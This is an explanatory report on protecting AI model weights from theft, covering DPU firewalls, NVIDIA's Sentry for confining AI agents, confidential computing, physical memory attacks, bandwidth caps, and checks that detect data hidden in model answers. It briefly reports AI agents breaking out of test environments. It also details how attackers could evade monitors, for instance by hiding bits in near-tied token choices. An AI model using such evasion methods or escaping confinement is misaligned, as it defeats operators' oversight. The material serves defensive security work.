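### A second software boundary for an AI data centre

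The two kinds of firewall complement each other because they tend to fail for different reasons. An AI data centre can put a simple box on its outside connections, where traffic is light enough to inspect, and use filters on its servers and network cards to control traffic inside. An attacker who steals a cloud password still has to get past the box, and one who breaks into the box still has to pass the checks on the storage system that holds the model weights.

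This protection depends on keeping the two separate. Suppose each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100, but if the same administrator's password opens both, it could be close to 1 in 10. Attackers who used FIRESTARTER could read the administrators' credentials on the firewall, so the cloud account should have different ones. A second filter from another maker also reduces the chance that one flaw defeats both.

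A firewall is still a computer, however, and a state attacker may control its software. If the model weights are reachable from the firewall and it has a 100-gigabit-per-second internet connection, the hardware can transmit a terabyte in 80 seconds.

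## Enforcement in separate chips and encrypted processors, 2017 to 2026

An attacker who takes over a server can change any filter that runs on its main processor. Amazon, and later NVIDIA, responded by moving the filters to a second, smaller computer inside the same server. Processor makers instead designed chips that hide a program's data from the operating system running it. Both methods rely on code, so they are software boundaries, but an attacker has to defeat more than the server's main software to get past them.

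### Amazon's Nitro cards

On a traditional cloud server, the hypervisor shares the main processor with a privileged management system that handles every tenant's network and storage traffic. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, moved these jobs onto separate cards after five years of trial and error, according to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020). It completed the design, called Nitro, in 2017 and has based every new type of virtual machine on it since the start of 2018.

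Nitro has three main parts:

- The cards, each with its own processor, handle networking, storage and control of the server. The network card applies customers' security groups, routes packets and wraps them in tunnels, as martoc (2019), in *Nitro*, noted.
- A security chip checks the server's low-level software when it starts and, according to AWS, protects that software from unauthorised changes.
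- A small hypervisor divides up the memory and processor time. It does not have to imitate disks and network cards, so it leaves out much of the code in which flaws such as VENOM appeared.

According to AWS, one of the cards, the Nitro Controller, is the server's only management connection to the rest of the cloud. AWS also claims that nobody, including its own employees, can log in to a Nitro server as an administrator.

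Outsiders can rarely check such a promise, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out. AWS therefore commissioned an architecture review from the security company NCC Group, which supported AWS's claims in 2023. AWS (2026) has since introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, with a mathematical proof that it keeps virtual machines apart. Rushby proposed this kind of proof for his separation kernel in 1981. AWS's proof does not show whether a customer's network rules are sensible.

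### A packet from a compromised server

When a customer rents a whole server and installs its own operating system, the provider has no hypervisor on that server to enforce its network rules, but it can enforce them on a data processing unit (DPU). NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN and Argus* describes such an arrangement, in which the company's BlueField-3 DPU keeps each tenant in a separate virtual network.

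Suppose the provider lets a training server contact a storage service and a job scheduler, and nothing else. An attacker gains root access, the highest level of privilege in the server's operating system, and tries to send a file to a machine on the internet:

1. The attacker switches off the server's own firewall and sends the first packet.
2. The operating system passes it to what looks like an ordinary network card. This is the DPU, which has its own processor, memory and operating system.
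3. The DPU looks up the packet's addresses and port in its own table. No rule allows the connection, so it drops the packet and records the attempt.
4. The attacker forges another server's address. The DPU can tell that the packet came from the server it is plugged into, and drops it too.
5. The attacker searches for the rule in order to delete it. The rule is in the DPU's memory, which the server cannot write to, and the DPU accepts new rules only from the provider's controller.

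The last step is true only if the provider has set up the card correctly. BlueField has a zero-trust mode that prevents the server's administrator from managing the card. In its ordinary mode, someone with root access on the server may be able to reset the card or replace its software. NVIDIA's guide therefore includes a check that the card is in zero-trust mode.

Even a correctly installed card leaves an attacker several options:

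| Weak point | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| The card's software | Exploit a flaw to take over the card and turn off its checks |
| The controller | Rewrite the rules on every card it manages |
| The policy | Use a connection that a careless rule allows, such as one to a storage service that outsiders can also read |
| Another connection | Send data through a second network card that the rules do not cover |

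In September 2025 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in the BlueField card's management interface that could have let an attacker with local access change the card's configuration.

The fastest links in an AI cluster also bypass the DPU. According to WWT, a company that designs and installs data centre equipment, these include the NVLink connections between accelerators in a rack and InfiniBand, a type of network that many training clusters use between racks. An attacker who controls one training server could therefore try to reach its neighbours over these links, where the DPU's rules do not apply. NVIDIA's software can still collect some information about InfiniBand traffic.

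The DPU's checks on individual files have a similar gap. Lockwood, who helped to design another company's storage product that uses the card, notes in *Vera BlueField-4 STX* that the checks work only with file storage. Many AI data centres keep most of their raw data in object storage, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as cheaper and easier to expand.

### NVIDIA Sentry

In September 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments at several companies, NVIDIA (2026) announced a platform for controlling such agents. A program called OpenShell confines each agent on the server's main processor, and another, Sentry, monitors it from a BlueField-4 card. NVIDIA compared this to a web browser, which isolates every page instead of trusting the people who wrote it.

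NVIDIA (2026) places the card on the server's only path to the model that directs the agent, so cutting the connection also stops the agent from getting further instructions. Sentry has two main components. One is a proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic and compares each request with the operator's rules. The other reads the server's memory from outside and, according to NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), can report every new process, its connections and a digital fingerprint of its program. Sentry can combine the two, for example by accepting a request only from a container with an approved fingerprint. It can also use small AI models to look for unusual behaviour in the agent's messages.

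NVIDIA claims that Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross its boundary and allows a server to run up to 20 per cent more agents, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that NVIDIA opposes broad restrictions on AI, which would probably reduce its accelerator sales. Neither article reports an independent test. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* describes it as an open question whether Sentry can reliably catch misbehaviour, because this depends on the operator's rules and on recognising the misbehaviour.

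If the claim about speed is true, Sentry could interrupt a theft of model weights very early. NVIDIA says BlueField can enforce policy at up to 800 gigabits per second. At that rate, half a gigabyte could leave in five milliseconds, about 0.05 per cent of a terabyte. But the response time is counted only from when Sentry detects a problem, and a harmful command may look like an ordinary request to an approved service.

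Sentry also makes the card more complicated. A DPU that checks addresses and ports runs relatively little code on data from the server, whereas Sentry's proxy, memory scanner and AI models all process data that an agent can influence. Firewall makers gave attackers more openings in much the same way, by adding features to their appliances. An operator could reduce this risk by putting the simple network rules and the inspection software on separate cards, so that a flaw in the inspection software would not let an agent rewrite the rules.

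### Confidential computing on an accelerator

A DPU controls the data that leaves a server but does not hide the data inside. Someone who controls the operating system or hypervisor can normally read the server's memory, including model weights on their way to the accelerators. Encrypting the disk does not prevent this, because a program has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Homomorphic encryption would allow calculations on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for large models.

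Confidential computing instead decrypts the weights only inside its hardware-isolated area, the trusted execution environment. On NVIDIA's H100 accelerator it usually works like this:

1. **Root of trust.** The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts, it also calculates a fingerprint of its low-level software.
2. **Protected areas.** The main processor starts a virtual machine whose memory it encrypts with a key that the hypervisor cannot read. The accelerator turns off its debugging functions and sets up an encrypted channel to the virtual machine.
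3. **Attestation.** The processor and the accelerator send signed reports of their identity and software to a verification service chosen by the model's owner.
4. **Key release.** If the reports match the owner's policy, a key server sends the decryption key for the weights to the protected virtual machine.
5. **Encrypted transfer.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator and sends them across the server's internal connection.
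6. **Processing.** The accelerator decrypts the weights and calculates with them in the clear. They stay in memory inside the same sealed package as the processor, so no readable copy crosses the circuit board.

In attestation, a chip reports what software it is running by returning Sign*ₖ*(*m*, *n*), where *m* is the fingerprint of the software, *n* is a random number that the verifier has just sent, and *k* is the chip's secret key. The verifier accepts the report if the signature belongs to a certified chip, *n* is the number it sent, and *m* is on its list of approved software. Changing even one byte of the software changes *m*, and the random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. But anyone who obtains *k* can sign a report for any software.

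Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights. The main processor forwards encrypted data, so its memory never holds the weights in readable form. This leaves an attacker one protected area to target instead of two, but the accelerator has to obtain the decryption key itself.

An employee who can both approve new programs and change the key server's policy could approve a program that copies the weights. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 therefore include auditing and signing the code in advance, and generating and storing the encryption key inside the protected environment. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the weights inside such environments from the start of training, so that even their owner cannot read them directly. An attacker could still steal the weights from an unprotected backup.

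Companies have begun to sell the two kinds of protection together. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* describes a product that combines Sentry with attestation of the processor, accelerator, firmware and container. A model's owner could send encrypted weights to a customer's data centre. Even at an air-gapped site, a local key server would release the decryption key only to approved machines.

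### What the encryption costs

Confidential computing slows a system mainly when data moves between the main processor and the accelerator. NVIDIA measured these encrypted transfers at about 4 gigabytes per second on early H100 systems. Filling the accelerator's 80 gigabytes of memory at that speed takes about 20 seconds, which matters little if the model's weights then stay there for days.

Questions and answers are much smaller than the weights, so the delay while a model is running is modest. Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested language models on the H100 and found an overhead of less than 7 per cent for most typical requests, falling almost to zero for large models and long texts. Chrapek and colleagues (2025) measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 per cent, which also shrank as the workload grew. With that loss, a service that needs 100,000 accelerators would need about 4,200 to 8,700 more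 to do the same work.

These figures come from running finished models. Training is harder to protect because anyone who can read the links between accelerators may learn parts of the model. On the H100, NVIDIA's main method for using several accelerators together left the NVLink connections unencrypted. The company added NVLink encryption in its next generation, Blackwell, and says it reduces performance only slightly.

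### Physical attacks in 2025

In the autumn of 2025, three sets of attacks showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the main processor's part of this protection. Each used a device placed between the processor and one of its memory modules, the removable boards that hold a server's ordinary memory. The attackers were also assumed to control the server's software, as a dishonest operator would.

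| Attack | Researchers | Physical access | Equipment cost | What the attack exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Brief access to install a device; older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Protected data on Intel processors; on AMD's, a tampered virtual machine could pass attestation |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Access to a running server's memory; DDR4 | Less than $1,000 | An Intel processor's attestation key |
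| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Access to a running server's memory; newer DDR5 | Less than $1,000 | Attestation keys and other secrets on Intel and AMD systems |

The attacks exploited a compromise that makes memory encryption fast. The processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically each time, and do not fully check that the memory has returned the latest version. An observer can therefore learn from repeated patterns, and someone who can interfere with the connection to memory may be able to substitute old data.

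None of the three attacks read the memory inside an accelerator's package, which is much harder to reach than a removable module. In the common H100 arrangement, however, the weights and their decryption key first pass through the main processor's memory. TEE.fail also showed that false reports from the main processor could make work running on an unprotected NVIDIA accelerator appear protected.

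An attacker can buy a genuine server, extract its attestation key in their own laboratory and use the key to sign a false report that the machine is secure, all without entering the target's data centre. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel or AMD processor, it may then send the attacker the decryption key for the weights. Guards at the AI company's building would not detect this. The owner can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to a list of individual chips known to be inside the building.

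Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks were outside their products' threat models. AMD said it did not plan to release a fix, and Intel advised customers to run the processors in physically secure places. Both positions are reasonable for a chip meant to protect customers from faulty or hostile software, but RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 also require the protected environment to resist physical attack.

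Physical security at the data centre has to provide the protection that the processor lacks. An operator can lock the racks, film them, require two people for every repair and inspect replacement memory before installing it. Sensors can detect an open case and erase the decryption keys, although an intruder may try to disable them. These precautions are harder to maintain in large AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware there fails every day and sometimes every hour, so technicians constantly have legitimate reasons to open the machines.

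### Management controllers and start-up firmware

A remote attacker who takes over a server's baseboard management controller can do some of what a technician at the rack can do, such as start the server from a different disk image or replace its firmware, the low-level software that runs before the operating system. The controller keeps working when the server is off, and security programs on the server cannot monitor it.

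In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, management controller software used by several large server makers. The flaw let an attacker who could reach the controller log in without a password. Three months later, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the first in a management controller to be listed.

Intruders can also hide programs in firmware, where they are hard to remove. In 2018 ESET found LoJax, a program that a group linked to Russia had written into the UEFI, the firmware that starts most modern computers. Because the UEFI is stored on its own chip, LoJax survived when the owner reinstalled Windows or replaced the hard drive.

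Attestation helps here because altered firmware has a different fingerprint, so the key server does not release the key. It does not help if the list of approved versions includes an old one with a known flaw. Amazon's design also places the Nitro security chip between the management controller and the main processor, where it can block requests from the controller. Other operators can keep the controllers on a network with no route to the internet and let administrators reach it only from dedicated computers. The separation has to work in both directions, since an intruder who controls a server may attack its controller from inside.

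### The dispute over access to the rack

Security specialists disagree about whether current data centres would protect model weights from someone who can reach the racks. Defenders of the large cloud providers argue that physical access to a server does not by itself give access to its data. In Amazon's data centres, the disks are encrypted and the servers have no administrator login. NCC Group examined this design and found no gap in it. On this view, a senior employee could not take a customer's model just by entering the building.

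Critics reply that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have repeatedly found ways around its protections. They think a moderately skilled team could extract readable weights from a typical rack while it runs the model. They also take Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper as evidence that ordinary data centres do not yet meet the standard it describes. The paper is weak evidence because it explains how to design a secure system and does not examine any particular data centre.

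The two sides are partly talking about different intruders. The Nitro review is good evidence about employees who try to get in through the management system, which is how most insiders would start. But it was a review of the architecture, and Amazon's claims about administrators do not cover days of physical attack in a laboratory. The attacks of 2025 support the critics, since academic researchers defeated the protections of current processors with cheap equipment. However, the researchers worked on their own machines, with no guards and as much time as they needed, and none of them took a large model's weights from a working AI rack.

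The defenders are probably right about a lone technician who has only a few minutes and is on camera. A state that can recruit several employees, or tamper with memory modules before they are delivered, has a much better chance, but no public test has measured how much better. To measure that, a skilled team would need several days with a working AI rack, including its accelerators and management controllers.

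## Limiting outbound bandwidth to stop the theft of model weights, 2023 to 2026

An attacker who has got past a server's software, network card and encryption still has to move the model weights out of the data centre. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a defence for this last step in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Model weights are enormous compared with what spies usually steal, such as emails or source code, and with the answers a model sends to its users. An operator could therefore cap outgoing data at a level that leaves room for the answers but makes copying the weights very slow, even if the attacker controls every server in the data centre.

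Greenblatt estimated a 25 per cent chance that limiting outbound bandwidth would cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60 per cent chance that it would be a useful line of defence, though without strong guarantees. He noted that he was not a security expert and that no specialist had reviewed the post.

### How long a theft takes

The time needed to send a file is:

t = 8S/r

Here *t* is the time in seconds, *S* is the size of the file in bytes after any compression, and *r* is the rate in bits per second at which the attacker can send data. The 8 converts bytes to bits. For one terabyte at 10 gigabits per second, *t* = 8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

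| Outbound rate | 1 terabyte | 6 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 556 days |

The limit has to apply to the combined traffic on every route out of the building. Capping the chat service at 1 megabit per second does not protect the weights if a storage server has its own 10-gigabit link to a partner, or if a fibre link to another data centre has no cap. Covert channels also add to the total, although each is slow.

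Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish three speeds of theft in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A fast theft is over before anyone can react. One that takes days or weeks gives a security team time to find it and cut the connection. If it takes years, the model may be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it. A bandwidth cap is therefore useful even if it only lengthens a theft from minutes to days, provided that someone is monitoring for it.

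### How much text a model produces

A cap can be low only if the model's legitimate output is small. Greenblatt estimated that output from the size of the model. A common rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (one of the learned numbers in the model). If customers then generated far more tokens than that, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. He concluded that the number of tokens a company's best model generates in its lifetime should be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its number of parameters, and might be similar.

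He tested this on an imaginary GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights. If it wrote a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would occupy 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

Greenblatt's forecast of the amount of text has held up better than his forecast of the size of the weights. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post, wrote that OpenAI's API handled 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. If a tenth of these were output, as the commenter guesses, OpenAI would produce about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens in six months, close to the 2 × 10¹⁴ that Greenblatt had projected for GPT-6 by another method. But the commenter estimates that the weights of current leading models take up only 1 to 10 terabytes.

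Compression has also not reached 0.1 bits per token. At about 1.5 bits, which is closer to what researchers have measured on chat text, six months of output would come to 30 terabytes, or 3 to 30 times the size of the weights. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure covers all its models, not just the best one. Still, it suggests that a bandwidth cap at a busy company can only slow the theft of the weights, not prevent it.

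### The objection from a terabyte a day

The 2026 post estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model's weights also take up about 1 terabyte. The main difficulty with a single cap is therefore that one high enough to let all the customers' answers through, about 93 megabits per second, would let a thief who took over the whole connection send out the weights in one day.

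The estimate miscounts the trillion tokens a day that pass through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, as 500 gigabytes. At two bytes each, they come to 2 terabytes. The author then assumes that half of the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. With the corrected total, this gives 4 terabytes a day, and a thief would need only six hours. If output is a tenth of the total, as the commenter assumes, the result is 0.8 terabytes a day. One terabyte a day is therefore a reasonable round figure, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

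### A separate cap for each site

A large company serves its customers from several data centres, and each can have its own cap. The same commenter estimated Google's output in mid-2025 at 7 terabytes a day. With a single company-wide cap at that level, a thief could take a 1-terabyte model in 3.4 hours. If ten data centres shared the work equally, each could be capped at 700 gigabytes a day, and a thief who controlled one of them would need 34 hours.

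This helps only if the attacker is confined to one site. An attacker who controls all ten sites can take a different tenth of the weights from each and again finish in 3.4 hours. Companies tend to run the same software and use the same administrative accounts everywhere, so an attacker who gets into one site may well get into the others.

### Compressing the answers

Greenblatt's main suggestion was to shrink legitimate traffic so that the operator can lower the cap. He divided the service between an inner data centre, which holds the valuable model, and an outer one, which deals with users. Both hold a copy of a weaker model that the company can afford to lose:

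1. The outer data centre receives a question and passes it to the inner one.
2. The valuable model writes an answer.
3. For each token of the answer, the inner copy of the weaker model calculates how likely that token was to come next. The inner data centre uses these probabilities to encode the answer.
4. The outer data centre makes the same calculations with its own copy, decodes the answer and sends it to the user.

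The encoding method, arithmetic coding, uses about −log₂*p* bits for a token to which the weaker model assigned probability *p*. A token takes 0.07 bits if its probability was 95 per cent, 1 bit if it was 50 per cent and about 10 bits if it was 1 in 1,000. Without compression, each token takes 15 to 17 bits. The method therefore works best when the weaker model predicts most of the better model's output.

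Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured the savings. In their main test, Mistral-7B, a small open model, made the predictions on real conversations between people and chatbots. They also trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model in one topic, and a program that chose an adapter from the user's question alone. The last column of the table shows one day divided by the compressed share.

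| Method | Compressed size, as a share of the original | Time to steal 1 terabyte if answers total 1 terabyte a day before compression |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, a standard compression program | 77% | 1.3 days |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 5.6 days |
| Mistral-7B with an adapter chosen from the question | 10% | 10 days |
| A shortened answer, then compressed (competition maths) | 3.4–3.9% | 26–29 days |

The 2026 post gives a more cautious 20 days for shortened answers. In that method the model rewrites its own answer as briefly as it can, so the user receives a different text. The researchers tested it only on maths and programming problems, where correctness is easy to check. Exact compression can also fail in practice, because both copies of the weaker model must calculate the same probabilities, and tiny numerical differences between machines can make the rest of an answer impossible to decode.

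The same researchers tried a more extreme method, based on the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The larger Claude Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its work. The inner data centre can compute Haiku's questions, so only the ten answers have to cross the boundary, as ten bits.

By the post's calculation, this could lengthen a theft to 250 days, but only if it worked for every question. On a set of school maths problems, the method corrected 23 per cent of the answers that Haiku got wrong and Opus could get right. Haiku corrected 19 per cent when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement on these problems came from rechecking its work. If an operator could send 30 per cent of answers this way and compressed the rest to 10 per cent of their size, the average would be about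 7 per cent, and a theft would take 14 days.

The inner data centre can keep some of the text a model writes, such as the long private reasoning that often comes before its answer, or the unused drafts when it writes several and picks one. Greenblatt also proposed giving the company's researchers computers beside the inner data centre, so that their heavy use of the model would not count towards the cap.

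### Compressing the stolen weights

A thief can also compress the weights to steal them faster. Brown and Mazeika calculated in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (2024) that attackers could shrink weights to as little as a sixteenth of their size with little loss of quality, because a stolen copy does not have to run quickly. They estimated that this could cut the time needed for a theft from months to days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also addresses this danger.

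A terabyte of model weights compressed by a factor of 16 takes up 62.5 gigabytes, which would take about 6 days to send at 1 megabit per second instead of 93. An operator who compresses answers to a tenth of their size can lower the outbound cap tenfold, to 100 gigabytes a day, but a thief could still send the compressed weights in 15 hours. The thief's factor of 16 more than cancels the operator's factor of 10. The factor of 16 may be too high for current models, since companies already compress many of them to save memory. If a model has already been reduced to a quarter of its original size, a thief who could reach the same final size would gain only a factor of 4.

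Greenblatt suggested making copying harder by frequently shuffling the neurons inside a model, an idea based on the December 2023 proposal "Gauge transformations for securing model inference". Changing the order of the neurons does not affect the model's answers, as long as the connections change to match. But a piece copied before a shuffle will not fit a piece copied after it. A thief who controls the servers may be able to put the neurons back into a standard order before copying them, but this takes extra work that the operator might notice.

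### Noticing that the service has stopped

The one-day figure assumes that the thief uses the whole connection, which would leave customers without answers until the theft was over. One reader of the post commented that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours.

A careful thief would use only the capacity that customers leave free. Suppose answers average 1 terabyte a day and the operator caps outbound traffic at 1.2 terabytes a day to allow for busy periods. A thief could send 1 terabyte of weights in 20 hours by using the whole cap, but customers would get no answers during that time. Using only the spare 0.2 terabytes a day would take five days without interrupting the service. If compression shrinks both the answers and the cap to a tenth, the slower method takes 50 days, or about three if the weights are also made 16 times smaller.

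The operator can detect this extra traffic by comparing the amount of outgoing data with the number and length of the answers. This comparison must run on a machine the attacker doesn't control, because the compromised servers could report false lengths. A thief who expects this check has to hide the weights inside the answers.

### Checking answers for hidden data

Steganography is the hiding of a message in innocent-looking material. A model often has several good choices for its next word, so a compromised server could write "large" to send a 0 and "big" to send a 1, and the answer would still read normally.

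An early proposal was to use a small model to flag improbable text. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, pointed out that such a filter could make many mistakes and still slow a theft. If an operator let 1 gigabyte a day leave unchecked, a thief would need 2,000 days to take 2 terabytes. The filter would easily stop raw weights, but a skilled attacker can hide data in text that looks probable.

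Rinberg and colleagues developed a stricter check, which relies on how a model chooses its words. The model gives every possible next token a score. The server then picks one with the help of pseudo-random numbers, which it calculates from a starting number called a seed. Given the same model, question and seed, an honest server should choose the same token every time. The check works in three steps:

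1. A logging system records each question, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server recalculates a random selection of the answers and compares them token by token.
3. If the differences are too many or too strange, the security team investigates.

Recalculating an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the trusted server already has the whole answer and can check all its tokens at once. The server cannot require an exact match, however, because accelerators round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are, and this can change which token is chosen when two have almost equal scores. In the experiments, rounding left the correct choice uncertain for about 2 per cent of tokens. If an attacker could choose between two tokens at each of those points, 1,000 tokens would carry about 20 hidden bits, compared with about 17,000 if the attacker could choose every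 token freely.

The researchers tested open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 real questions. For one of the largest, they calculated that tokens passing the check could carry less than 0.5 per cent of the information that unchecked output could, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days. The rate of false alarms is less clear, because the paper gives it as below 1 in 100 tokens in one place and as 1 in 10,000 in another. For 500-token answers, the first rate would mean up to five false flags per answer and the second would mean one in every 20 answers.

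The theft takes about 200 days whether or not the operator compresses the answers, because the hidden data is in the choice of tokens, which compression leaves unchanged. The thief could still reduce this to about 12 days by shrinking the weights 16 times. The bandwidth cap remains useful in case the check fails.

The result also depends on the trusted server and the log being free from tampering, and on the attacker being unable to predict which answers the server will check. The attacker must also have no other channel, such as varying the time between messages.

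### What the follow-up tests found

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, asked how an operator should combine many small pieces of evidence, a question Rinberg and colleagues had left open. The most obvious rule is to raise the alarm at the first token that their method classes as dangerous. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried this rule on four open models, it missed every attack by a server that did not know the seed and raised false alarms on nearly every series of honest answers.

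Their alternative keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises after an answer with a mismatch that rounding does not easily explain, and otherwise falls or stays the same. If at most 10 per cent of honest answers contain such a mismatch, the largest permitted step multiplies the score by 5.5 after a mismatch and halves it after any other answer. The system averages several such scores and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. However long it runs, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, provided that the questions, the model and the servers stay like those used to set it up.

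The new method caught every simulated attack by a server without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker with the seed can see which tokens are nearly tied and hide data only in those, and the method caught only some of these attacks. On one Qwen model, it typically took 85 answers to catch an attacker who hid 0.026 bits per token. On another, it had still not caught an attacker who hid 0.030 bits per token when the tests stopped at 250 answers.

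At 500 billion tokens a day, or a terabyte at two bytes per token, a leak of 0.030 bits per token comes to 1.9 gigabytes a day. A thief would need about 530 days to steal a terabyte of weights at that rate, or 33 days after compressing them by a factor of 16. But stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, fewer than 20 long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method can slow the theft of weights but cannot protect small secrets.

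### Anthropic's limits since May 2025

Anthropic adopted outbound bandwidth limits with Claude Opus 4, which it announced on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The limits are part of its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which it introduced to reduce the risk of someone misusing its models to develop chemical or other weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft, and that security systems can then block the traffic. Setting up the limits also required the company to find out how data left its systems.

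In the announcement, Anthropic expected that its bandwidth limits would "over time" become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed, even for an attacker who had largely taken over its systems. This implies that the limits were not yet low enough in May 2025. In the accompanying report, Anthropic says that its security measures protect against non-state attackers, whereas RAND called for hardware limits on output at SL4, the level meant to stop state-backed groups.

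Little public evidence shows how strictly Anthropic has enforced the limits since then. Its February 2026 risk report and its Claude Opus 4.6 risk report both have sections on model weight security, but these are the company's own accounts, and no outsider appears to have published a test of the limits.

Critics have focused on a different weakness, the cloud companies that host the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy) argues that the weights are at most as secure as these companies. Limiting outbound bandwidth does not address this criticism, because a cloud company employee with access to the racks could steal the weights without using the network.

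### What it takes to lift a cap

Most network equipment can limit traffic in software. An administrator sets a limit, and a router, firewall or DPU delays or drops any traffic above it. This is cheap and lets the operator allow short bursts while capping the daily total, or raise the limit when a new product attracts more customers. But an attacker who steals the administrator's password can also raise the limit.

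A hardware cap depends on what the link can physically carry. If the only transmitter in the building cannot run faster than 100 megabits per second, no command can make it send a terabyte in less than 22 hours. Operators have to choose the equipment carefully, because many network ports can run at several speeds set by software, and limiting a 10-gigabit port to 100 megabits per second this way is still a software cap.

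| Where the cap is | What an attacker must control to lift it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A setting on the server or in the cloud account | The server, or an administrator's credentials | Attackers often obtain these early in a break-in |
| A rule on a router, firewall or DPU | The device's software, or the system that manages it | A flaw in the device can remove the cap |
| A simple separate device that counts bytes and cuts the link | The device's own program; if it accepts changes only through a local socket, someone in the building | A fault can stop the whole service |
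| A link with no faster mode | Someone in the building who can replace the equipment or connect another link | The operator cannot raise the cap remotely for a busy day |

One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that the main advantage of a bandwidth limit is its simplicity. A small processor that only counts bytes is much easier to trust than a modern server, much as Rushby's kernel was easier to check than a full operating system. Greenblatt wanted several such counters, with optical splitters copying the light in the outgoing fibre to each one. Some would be made by unusual manufacturing processes, in case a supplier had tampered with the common ones. Each counter could show its total on an attached screen, without a network connection. These counters can warn staff, but they do not slow traffic.

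Hardware and software caps work well together. A hardware cap fixes only the maximum speed, so a 100-megabit-per-second link could still carry about 1.1 terabytes in a day, even if customers needed only 200 gigabytes. A software rule can enforce the lower daily limit. If an attacker removes that rule, the hardware cap still leaves the operator most of a day to notice before a terabyte of uncompressed weights is stolen. Some designs for SL5 data centres also put a cap in hardware.

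### Secrets that are too small to slow down

A bandwidth limit protects only large secrets. The sizes in this table are examples, and the times assume a very strict cap of 1 megabit per second.

| What the attacker sends | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.0003 seconds |
| A command that attacks another computer | 10 kilobytes | 0.08 seconds |
| The source code for a training method | 10 megabytes | 80 seconds |
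| An adapter that specialises a model | 100 megabytes | 13 minutes |
| The weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 93 days |

A thief who already has an encrypted copy of a model's weights may need only the decryption key, and a stolen password or access key can let an outsider use the model without copying it. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights, so a cap on outgoing data would have made no difference.

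Algorithmic ideas are equally hard to contain. If a company's lead depends more on its methods than on any one model, outbound limits protect the model weights, which are the less important asset.

Distillation also avoids the cap, because it uses answers that the cap has to let through. Suppose a competitor collects 10 million answers of 500 tokens each to train an imitation. At two bytes per token, the answers come to 10 gigabytes, or 1 per cent of what a service sending a terabyte a day sends in one day. Limits on each customer's account are a better defence against this. An attacker inside the data centre could also use the company's accelerators to train a smaller copy and then send that out. Greenblatt thought this would be hard to hide, since it would occupy many accelerators for a long time. He was more concerned that an intruder might leave the weights in place and run the model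 there without monitoring.

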